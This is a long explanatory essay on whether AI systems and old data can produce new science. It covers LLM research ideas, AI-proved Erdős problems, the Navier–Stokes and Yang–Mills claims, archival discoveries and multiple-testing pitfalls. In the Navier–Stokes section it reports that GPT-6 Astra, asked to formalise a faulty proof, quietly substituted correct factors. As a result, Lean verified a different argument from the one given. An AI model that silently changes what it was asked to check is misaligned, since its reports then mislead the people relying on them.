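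This is still a single success, and nobody has published a count of the attributions that models got wrong. A wrong name given confidently would also take longer to check than the right one took to find, especially if the documents are on paper in another country.

### How many of the ideas are new?

Reviewers often think that ideas from language models are original. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed those ideas and a model's without knowing which were which. On average, the reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible than the researchers'.

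For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 research proposals written by models. For 12 of the 50, the experts found an earlier paper that the model had paraphrased or borrowed from heavily without citing it, and the researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed the resemblance. Most of the other 38 also resembled earlier work to some degree, and only a few seemed completely new. Plagiarism detection software mostly missed the copying because the models had changed the wording.

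The estimate is rough because it is based on only fifty proposals, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 14 to 37 per cent. The proposals also came from one field and from models that are now old. The study probably underestimates the copying in its own sample, because an expert can miss a source. The two studies are compatible, since a reviewer who doesn't know the source of an idea will think it is new.

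Models are poor at checking whether their findings are new. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tested Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers, in 2025, it classed a standard technique for training neural networks as a new idea. Larger claims now face similar disputes. Solutions to some Erdős problems turned out to be in old papers. After Anthropic announced a new enzyme system, a University of Copenhagen researcher said he had already described it in unpublished work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

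One remedy is to make the model show which papers an idea comes from. Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HypER*, trained a small model on chains of medical papers in which each paper builds on the one before, and on chains they had broken by inserting irrelevant papers. The model learned to find the breaks and to write a hypothesis from a sound chain. Its hypotheses scored 0.327 for how well evidence supported them, slightly more than the 0.305 scored by the same model without the training. The training labels came from a larger language model, which agreed with an expert only about 63 per cent of the time on whether one paper depended on another.

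### Theories from thousands of papers

The largest test of whether the ideas are true comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a system that writes scientific theories about artificial intelligence. For each of 100 questions, it finds up to 100 papers, extracts the relevant results into a standard form and has a language model write theories that explain them. Each theory contains one or more laws, the conditions under which each law should hold and the evidence for it. The team produced 2,856 theories, some from papers and some from the model's memory alone. They asked for accurate theories in half of the runs and novel ones in the other half.

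They then tested the theories, which used papers only up to June 2025, against later work. A second model worked out what each law predicted, searched papers published between July and December 2025 for experiments that tested the predictions, and judged whether the results supported them.

| Instruction and source | Laws that a later paper tested | Tested predictions that the results supported |
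|---|---|---|
| Be accurate, from memory | 45% | 88% |
| Be accurate, from papers | 51% | 90% |
| Be novel, from memory | 4% | 34% |
| Be novel, from papers | 16% | 61% |

Reading papers made little difference when the goal was accuracy, but when the goal was novelty it raised the share of supported predictions from about a third to three-fifths. This suggests that the papers contain information the model can't recall, and that this information is most useful away from well-known results. Reading the papers also cost almost seven times as much as working without them.

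The novel laws were much riskier even when the model had the papers. By the end of 2025, about 10 per cent of them (0.16 × 0.61) had been tested and supported, compared with about 46 per cent of the accurate ones. The other novel laws aren't necessarily false, since no paper had tested 84 per cent of them. The model was also overconfident, giving the novel laws written from papers an average 76 per cent chance of being true, while 61 per cent of the tested predictions held up.

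Even 61 per cent may be too high. Jansen and colleagues point out that researchers often don't publish negative results, so a literature search will find too little evidence against a law. A language model did the judging, and the test has no comparison with predictions a researcher could have made without a theory, some of which would also have come true.

The novelty scores are even less reliable. For a sample of 100 laws of each kind, a model compared each law only with the 66 to 71 papers found for its question. Among the accurate laws, it judged that 69 per cent of those from memory described a new effect, but only 36 per cent of those from papers. The laws from memory may have looked newer simply because they repeated papers outside that small set. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found this kind of repetition in a quarter of the proposals they examined.

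## What have machines derived in mathematics, where no observation is needed?

By the autumn of 2026, language models had settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades, including one that Paul Erdős posed in 1931. Computers have checked some of the proofs step by step. Many others have had little checking, and mathematicians are still working out how much in them is new.

Mathematics is the extreme case of latent knowledge. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so finding a proof takes computation and insight but no new data. Proofs are much easier to check than to find. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects any proof with a gap.

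In principle, a computer could prove any provable statement by trying every possible proof, shortest first. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If each step offered only ten choices, a computer that checked a billion proofs a second would need about 3,000 years to try every 20-step proof and about 32 trillion years to try every 30-step proof. Real proofs are much longer. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to write out in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A mathematician or a program therefore has to guess which few steps are worth trying.

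### Ten solutions that already existed

Erdős posed many hundreds of problems before he died in 1996, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had dealt with ten of them that were "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

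Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

GPT-5 had still been useful, because the person who kept the list had not known about these papers. The mathematician Terence Tao thought searching the literature was the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Such searches are particularly helpful when authors use different terms for the same thing.

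The mistake was to confuse retrieval, which finds an answer already in the record, with derivation, which produces a new argument. The two are hard to tell apart from the answer alone, because a model can reproduce a proof from its training data without citing it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises Tao's view that solutions lie on a spectrum, from copying a published proof to recombining known results in ways that can count as real research.

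### Sixty-eight problems without published answers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath Erdős with Bloom to test derivation. From the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought hardest and most interesting, including only those whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access, only a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

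Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts. Epoch AI then gave it more attempts, some with larger budgets, and the total rose to five. These attempts cost more than $220,000 altogether, or about $44,000 per solution.

| Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
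|---|---|---|---|
| 1: How small can a set's largest number be if every selection from the set has a different total? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: Can a network need infinitely many colours if every finite part is close to needing only two? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
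| 548: How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: How fast can the number of links grow if a network avoids a given pattern? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, from 1931, concerns how small the largest number can be in a set of n positive whole numbers if every selection from the set has a different total. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the largest number in the second is smaller. With n powers of 2 the largest number is 0.5 × 2ⁿ, and the best earlier construction had reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the multiplier could not fall below some fixed positive number. Astra disproved this by proving that the multiplier can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

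Erdős and Vera Sós posed Problem 548 in 1962. It concerns trees, which are connected networks without loops. They conjectured that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every tree with k points. When k is 3, for example, the only tree is two links that share a point, and any network with more than n/2 links must contain it.

Adamczewski and Bloom call Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Let m be the number of links. The proof counts the ways of putting the points in order and then choosing a point linked to the first one. There are 2m(n − 1)! of these, because each link has two ends and the other n − 1 points can come in any order. The harder part shows that if some tree with k points is missing from the network, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways. So

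2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2.

A network with more links than this must therefore contain every such tree. The proof seems to use only mathematics known in 1962, which makes it one of the clearest examples of latent knowledge that a machine has found.

The score of 2 out of 68 may understate what the model could do, because it could find an argument but run out of money before it finished writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported on 29 October that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions. That total includes solutions by anyone, including people, but many came from the manuscripts that OpenAI published that month.

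### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had proved that one can. The company said that about 10,000 AI agents had worked together for 88 hours and that another model took 17 hours to produce a Lean version of the proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

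In the proof, a vortex tightens and spins faster while a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI says the proof settles two of the institute's official statements of the problem. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", presumably the external force. The institute has said that the problem is "apparently" solved but that the proof still needs checking.

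Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said, "The paper is not written for humans" (NPR, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

The Lean check does not show that the paper's own proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The check therefore confirmed the theorem but not the original proof.

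They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Anyone who wants to use the paper's intermediate results still has to check them.

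It is also unclear how much of the proof came from the record. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on closely related equations, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, some of the solution came from unpublished work. Even by its own account, OpenAI put its effort into the problem after hearing rumours that the two had solved a related one, which was a useful hint that the problem could now be solved.

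### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. They include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. These figures don't give a success rate, because one group can cover several problems and OpenAI chose what to publish.

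OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it has released neither the model nor the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advises treating this account as unverified until others can repeat the work.

About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error on 7 October, the day after publication, and revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4 per cent of the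 total, but the true error rate could be higher because mathematicians had barely started reading the work. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Refereeing all 722 manuscripts would be slow. First Proof, a project that tested AI systems on ten problems with unpublished solutions, needed 30 experts to judge 39 proofs, with two or three experts on each. At that rate, the manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 reviews. Some are also very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some as AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought those he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

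OpenAI's next set of claims, on 26 October, included a result on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Another Clay prize asks for a proof that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense and that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claimed only the existence part. Five physicists recruited to assess the work said on 10 November that they were satisfied after comparing the Lean proof with the problem, but that they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written version. Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objects that the official problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. If so, the Lean proof could be correct without proving what the institute asked for.

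### How much was recombination?

Bloom, who knows the Erdős problems best, says many of those that AI has solved were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. But he calls AI's solutions to three famous problems a "watershed moment". One of them disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. That proof is 18 pages long and took 1.2 million lines to formalize in Lean.

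Other specialists have traced particular results to earlier papers. Groups are the algebraic structures that describe symmetry, and the soficity problem asks whether finite permutations can approximate all of them. Astra's main step on this problem combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called Astra's result "creative and at the same time elementary".

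The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told The Economist that he thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s, so in his view the main thing missing was labour (Mint republished the article as *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). By contrast, a solution that Quanta Magazine describes needed a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems.

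Recombination is to be expected if many theorems are latent in existing work, and it doesn't make a result trivial. Specialists had worked on problem 548 for more than 60 years without finding the short argument. It is also hard to measure what share of results come from recombination. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that experts need time to distinguish a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change in existing methods that everyone had missed.

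### From theorems to experiments

A wrong proof in mathematics wastes little more than computing time, an advantage that most sciences lack. Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures in the fixed test, but Lean would have rejected any faulty proof, so the failures produced no false theorems. A biologist with 68 proposed drug targets has to test each one in a laboratory, and some of the experiments will produce wrong results.

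Long arguments are also safer in mathematics. An inference that joins published findings becomes less reliable with every uncertain link, but a Lean proof can run to a million lines without losing reliability, because Lean's kernel checks every line. The remaining risks are a bug in the kernel and a formal statement that doesn't mean what people think it means.

A correct theorem about equations may not describe the world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules, so the proof that they can break down by producing an infinite speed does not show that water can reach one. Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments very accurately, and Witten doubts that the existence proof will change how they work.

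Outside mathematics, derivation helps most in sciences with well-tested equations, where a proof or an exact calculation can reveal consequences that nobody has worked out, as BootLoops did for particle collisions. It helps much less when the premises are uncertain or missing. In HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, Vishnu Jejjala of the University of the Witwatersrand says that choosing the right physical principles is a different task from proving a stated theorem. For Yang–Mills, the theory and a strategy already existed, and a computer could check the answer line by line. Physicists have no agreed theory of quantum gravity to start from, and Jejjala's colleague Kevin Goldstein thinks the biggest obstacle is experimental, because the energies at which quantum gravity's effects would show are hard to reach.

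## What do existing data sets hold that nobody has looked for?

In most sciences a finding needs an observation, but somebody may have already made it. Researchers have found a new kind of astronomical event, a clue to the immune system of bacteria and more than 130,000 unknown viruses in data that other people had collected for different purposes. Nobody had searched the data for these things because they had no reason to ask the question, they had nothing to compare the data with, or the search cost too much. Searching stored data also produces false findings, because a large data set contains many associations that arise by chance. Journals have recently published hundreds of weak papers drawn from a single US health survey.

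### A radio burst recorded in 2001

On 24 July 2001 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded a burst of radio waves that lasted less than five milliseconds. Duncan Lorimer of West Virginia University and his colleagues published it six years later as the first known fast radio burst. The telescope had been surveying the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies near our own, observing 209 positions for 2.3 hours each. The equipment stored a thousand one-bit samples a second for each of 96 frequency channels in each of 13 beams, so the whole survey took up only about 270 gigabytes.

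The survey team was looking for pulsars, stars that emit radio pulses at regular intervals, and a single burst doesn't repeat. It is also hard to see in the raw data, because electrons in space delay low frequencies more than high ones. The delay in milliseconds is

delay ≈ 4.15 × DM × (1/f₁² − 1/f₂²),

where f₁ and f₂ are the lowest and highest frequencies in gigahertz, and DM, the dispersion measure, is the number of electrons along the path. The 2001 burst had a DM of 375, so it took about 350 milliseconds to sweep from 1.52 down to 1.23 gigahertz. A program has to guess the DM, shift the channels back into line and add them up before the burst stands out.

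In 2006, Maura McLaughlin and colleagues reported stars that emit only occasional bursts, which they had found in stored data from another Parkes survey. This gave astronomers a reason to search old recordings for single pulses. Lorimer's student David Narkevic then searched the Magellanic recordings and found the burst. Our galaxy could account for only about 25 of the burst's 375 units of dispersion measure (DM), so the source had to be much further away.

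The single archived burst left room for doubt, because another 90 hours of observation found no repeat and the Parkes telescope also picked up similar signals that clearly came from Earth. In 2013 astronomers reported four more bursts from new observations, which persuaded most of the field that the bursts were real. Two years later the Parkes staff traced the signals from Earth to people opening the door of a microwave oven while it was running.

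In 2019 Songbo Zhang and colleagues searched the same recordings as Lorimer's team, but over a wider range of DM, and found a second burst, from March 2001, with a DM of about 1,190. It had gone unnoticed for 18 years, including the 12 years after Lorimer's team reported the first burst.

### The repeats later named CRISPR

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University published the sequence of a gene in the bacterium *E. coli*. Next to it they found five copies of a 29-letter sequence, separated by 32-letter stretches that all differed from one another. They wrote that they did not know what the repeats were for. Other biologists found similar repeats in other microbes, and in 2002 a Dutch group working with Francisco Mojica of the University of Alicante named them CRISPR.

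Mojica searched public DNA databases for the stretches between the repeats, called spacers. His early searches found nothing, but in 2003 a spacer from one strain of *E. coli* matched P1, a phage that the strain was already known to resist. He extended the search to about 4,500 spacers and found 88 that matched known sequences, about two-thirds of them from phages or other mobile DNA that infect the same kind of microbe. In 2005 he proposed that the repeats were part of an immune system that stores pieces of past invaders. Scientists at the food company Danisco confirmed this by experiment in 2007.

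The clue took 18 years to emerge, mainly because the databases had to grow first. GenBank, the main public collection of DNA sequences, held about 15 million letters at the end of 1987 and about 45 billion at the end of 2004. Even then, 98 per cent of Mojica's spacers matched nothing, probably because biologists had sequenced so few phages. Ishino's team could not have worked out the function in 1987, no matter how carefully they read the record.

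### Viruses in other people's samples

When biologists sequence the genetic material in a sample, such as soil or the gut of a mouse, they usually deposit the raw output in a public archive. The output includes sequences from viruses that happened to be in the sample. Robert Edgar, Artem Babaian and colleagues built a system called Serratus to search for these viruses, and published the results in *Nature* in 2022. They searched 5.7 million data sets containing 10.2 petabases, or about 10 million billion letters, for the gene for an enzyme that nearly all RNA viruses need to copy themselves.

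Edgar's team found 131,957 RNA viruses new to science in a public archive of sequencing data. About 15,000 were known before. The search took 11 days and cost about $24,000, or 18 cents per new virus, not counting what the original teams spent on collecting and sequencing the samples. Some of the data had been public for more than a decade. The search became practical once the archive was available in commercial cloud computing centres, where the team could rent thousands of processors next to the data.

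A "virus" here means a gene fragment that differs from every known one by more than a set amount. The sequence usually doesn't show whether the virus infects the animal in the sample, its food or a microbe living on it, and it gives no direct evidence about disease. Serratus also searched by resemblance to known viral enzymes, so it missed very unusual ones. In 2024 another team searched about 10,500 data sets with a neural network that uses a protein's predicted shape as well as its sequence. The team reported some 162,000 likely virus species, including whole groups that earlier searches had missed.

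### Hubble's archive

Astronomers reuse old data more routinely than most scientists do. Hubble's observations become public after a short period in which only the original team can use them. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the telescope's science programme, classes a paper as archival when its authors were not on the team that proposed the observations. Archival papers have generally outnumbered those by the original teams since the mid-2000s.

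Most studies that reuse existing data use it to answer a new question, so the share of such studies does not measure how many discoveries were overlooked. But some data sets contain things that nobody had noticed. In 2008 astronomers using telescopes on the ground announced three planets orbiting a star called HR 8799. Other astronomers then reprocessed images that Hubble had taken of the star in 1998, using better methods for removing its glare. They found the outermost planet in 2009 and the other two in 2011. The old images extended the record of the planets' movements back by ten years, which no new observation could have done.

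### Thirty-three forgotten MXenes

MXenes are materials a few atoms thick that researchers are testing for batteries, water filters and electronics. Their general formula is Mₙ₊₁XₙTₓ, where M is a metal, X is carbon or nitrogen, and T stands for atoms such as chlorine or oxygen attached to the surface. Researchers first described them as a family in 2011, but chemists had made compounds with this structure before. For example, in 1986 John Corbett's laboratory in Iowa described Zr₂CCl₂, a layered compound of zirconium, carbon and chlorine that fits the formula with n = 1.

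A team from Linköping University in Sweden, with partners in Estonia and Finland, searched systematically for such compounds and published the results in *Science* on 29 October 2026. According to Wataru Nakamura (2026) of WirelessWire News, the team trained a program on the structure of MXenes and used it to compare the arrangement of atoms in database entries. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial rescató del olvido 33 materiales* (2026) reports that the search found 56 compounds in two large repositories that closely matched this structure. Nobody had recognised 33 of them as MXenes, although chemists had made several of them decades before the name existed.

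The remaining 23 were therefore already known as MXenes. Finding them is reassuring about the search, though a program trained on known MXenes should find them. The claim about the 33 is also easier to check than a link between a drug and a disease, because whether a compound is an MXene depends on where its atoms are, and the databases already contained that information. The compounds' labels had hidden them, much as index terms had hidden the fish oil papers from Swanson's readers.

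The team used what it learned to make 18 compounds, some of them already known. Eleven are new MXenes containing rare earths, a group of metals that can make a material magnetic. The other seven came from a faster method, in which a briefly ignited reaction produces enough heat to finish by itself in a few minutes. Calculations suggest that many of the rare-earth compounds are semiconductors, but the team still has to confirm some of the predicted properties by measurement, and nobody has shown that any of the 18 is useful.

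Johanna Rosén, who led the work, told reporters that new findings in her field often turn out to have been known for decades, for instance from work in Germany in the 1970s, according to The News' *AI found 33 overlooked MXenes hiding in old databases*.

### What Claude's agents found in phage DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual arrangement of genes in jumbo phages, which have exceptionally large genomes. The finding was the first result from a biology research group the company had set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the work as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

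The search was for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists normally use software that looks for relatives of known enzymes and sorts them by features chosen in advance. In the Anthropic preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that such software misses unusual features that nobody thought to include. An expert reading the sequences can notice these features, but no expert can keep up with databases that double in size every four years. The researchers wanted to know whether language models could do some of this reading.

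The team gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins and asked them to find new reverse transcriptase systems. One agent planned and ran each task, another reviewed it, and agents could open further tasks. In 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read, according to the preprint's figures as given in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic rounded these in its announcement to 950 agents, 3,500 candidates and a shortlist of 20.

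According to Constantin, an agent found the new system while reading the DNA beside an odd-looking enzyme, and noted that a repeated sequence was visible "by eye". Before filing a report, the agent counted the copies and searched known systems and published papers for a match. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function and between 3 and 21 copies of a unit about 200 letters long. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claim of novelty applies to the rest of the system.

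There is some evidence that the repeats do something. In published data from an earlier experiment on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, RNA copied from the repeats made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Anthropic's laboratory found that the array produces distinct short RNAs. But the company has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and it does not know what ART is for, just as nobody knew what CRISPR was for in 1987.

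Many biologists thought Anthropic had claimed too much. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a biologist's widely shared post, which argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Scripps News reported that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, so experts had guided the agents.

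This last objection is hard to assess because Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases but did not publish the exact prompts. A broad brief still leaves the agent to judge what is interesting. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called this a real change from asking a model to analyse one data set.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a different problem. He said that he had found the same systems in 2022 and that he and his colleagues, who call them jumbotrons, had studied them ever since. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, first published in The New York Times) gives his account. He consulted for ReNegade Therapeutics, which in 2023 filed a patent on a number of reverse transcriptases, including these, and listed him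 as a co-inventor. His group had not published a paper on them, but they had used Claude for three years for coding, drafting and other tasks, and he had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons.

Mestre also said that a year earlier his group had analysed the same phage RNA data that Claude's agents later retrieved, and had told Claude what they found. He worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. The company replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not read them.

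The evidence that Mestre's group found the systems first is good. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said he and others had discussed them with Mestre for years, and The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seemed to document the research. There is much less evidence that Mestre's work reached the model. He said he could not show that Anthropic took it, and thought it more likely that people had directed the search to a greater degree than the word "autonomous" suggests. The DNA was public, so another group looking for the same kind of enzyme could have found the same systems without his help.

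The patent filing complicates Anthropic's reply, because patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing. If ReNegade's application was published on that schedule, the enzymes were in the public record by 2025, though the repeats may not have been. ART would then have been partly described already, with its most interesting feature still unnoticed in public databases.

### The flood of papers from one health survey

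An association between two columns of a table is harder to verify than a repeat in a stretch of DNA, because some associations appear by chance. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 5,000 people in the United States each year. It covers diet, blood tests, habits and illnesses, and anyone can download the results for free. Researchers have used the data for decades, including for valuable work on lead in children's blood.

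In 2025 Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues at the University of Surrey reported in *PLOS Biology* that NHANES had become a source of formulaic papers. Each reports an association between one possible cause, such as a vitamin level, and one condition, such as depression. The team found 341 of these papers. Journals published about four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to early October. Few of the conditions have a single cause, and many papers used only some years of the survey without explaining why.

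The team examined 28 of the papers, all about depression. When they corrected for the number of associations tested, the results of only 13 remained statistically significant. Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills and AI writing tools explain much of the increase. They base this on the papers' timing and similarity, which don't show how any particular paper was produced.

Later in 2025, Spick and colleagues found about 400 papers that repeated an association already published from NHANES, and showed that chatbots could rewrite such a paper well enough to pass plagiarism checks. They also found unusually fast growth in papers from other open health data sets, including UK Biobank, which follows half a million British volunteers. Publishers including PLOS and Frontiers have since tightened their rules for such submissions.

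### A thousand tests

By convention, researchers call an association significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose somebody tests 1,000 associations and none of them is real. The expected number of significant results is

1,000 × 0.05 = 50.

Each of the 50 could become a paper with a correct calculation and a false conclusion.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005, and the chance of even one false positive among the thousand falls to about 5 per cent. This is safe but also removes most real associations that are not very strong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which

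p(k) ≤ (k / number of tests) × 0.05,

then accepts every result up to that rank. This aims to keep false results to about 5 per cent of those accepted.

A researcher can instead split the data, look for associations in one part and test only the promising ones in the other. Of 1,000 false associations, about 50 would pass in the first part. Of those, 2.5 per cent, or about one, would also pass in the second part with an effect in the same direction.

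To compare the methods, suppose that 50 of the 1,000 associations are real, and that each of these has an 80 per cent chance of being significant at the 5 per cent level in the full data set. The expected results are roughly as follows.

| Method | Real associations found (of 50) | False associations accepted (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40 | 48 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 14 | 0.7 |
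| Half the data held out | 13 | 1.2 |

Without correction, more than half of the significant results are false. Correcting for the number of tests removes nearly all of the false results but also about two-thirds or more of the real ones. The data contain evidence for all 50 real associations, but not enough to distinguish most of them from chance among so many tests. Larger samples would help, and so would testing fewer, more plausible associations, because the share of significant results that are false depends on how many of the tested associations are real. The same is true of links that programs propose from papers.

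Corrections work only if somebody knows how many tests there were. A paper on one vitamin and one illness reports a single test, but its authors may have tried hundreds of pairs first, or hundreds of other teams may each have tried one. Choosing among years of data adds hidden tests too. Between 1999 and 2018 NHANES released its data in ten two-year blocks. If an association is not real, the chance that it looks significant in at least one of the ten is

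1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by writing down the association they expect before a new block comes out, then testing it on the new data. But the new block would share any flaw in how the survey works. For example, people who take vitamin pills may also be richer and smoke less. The pills could then be associated with good health in every block, and remain so after any correction for multiple tests, even if they did nothing.

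## Can cause and effect be established from records without a new experiment?

Records can establish cause and effect in some cases, but only with assumptions that the data can't fully confirm. Researchers have tested this by analysing records as if they came from a trial and comparing the result with that of a real trial. The results tend to agree when doctors were choosing between similar drugs and the records include whatever guided the choice, and agree much less often otherwise.

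### Adjusting for a confounder

In the vitamin pill example, wealth is a confounder, a factor that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Confounders can even make a helpful treatment look harmful. Suppose a hospital has records of 500 patients with a severe form of an illness and 500 with a mild form, and its doctors gave a drug mostly to the severely ill patients.

| Patients | Treated | Treated who recovered | Untreated | Untreated who recovered |
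|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

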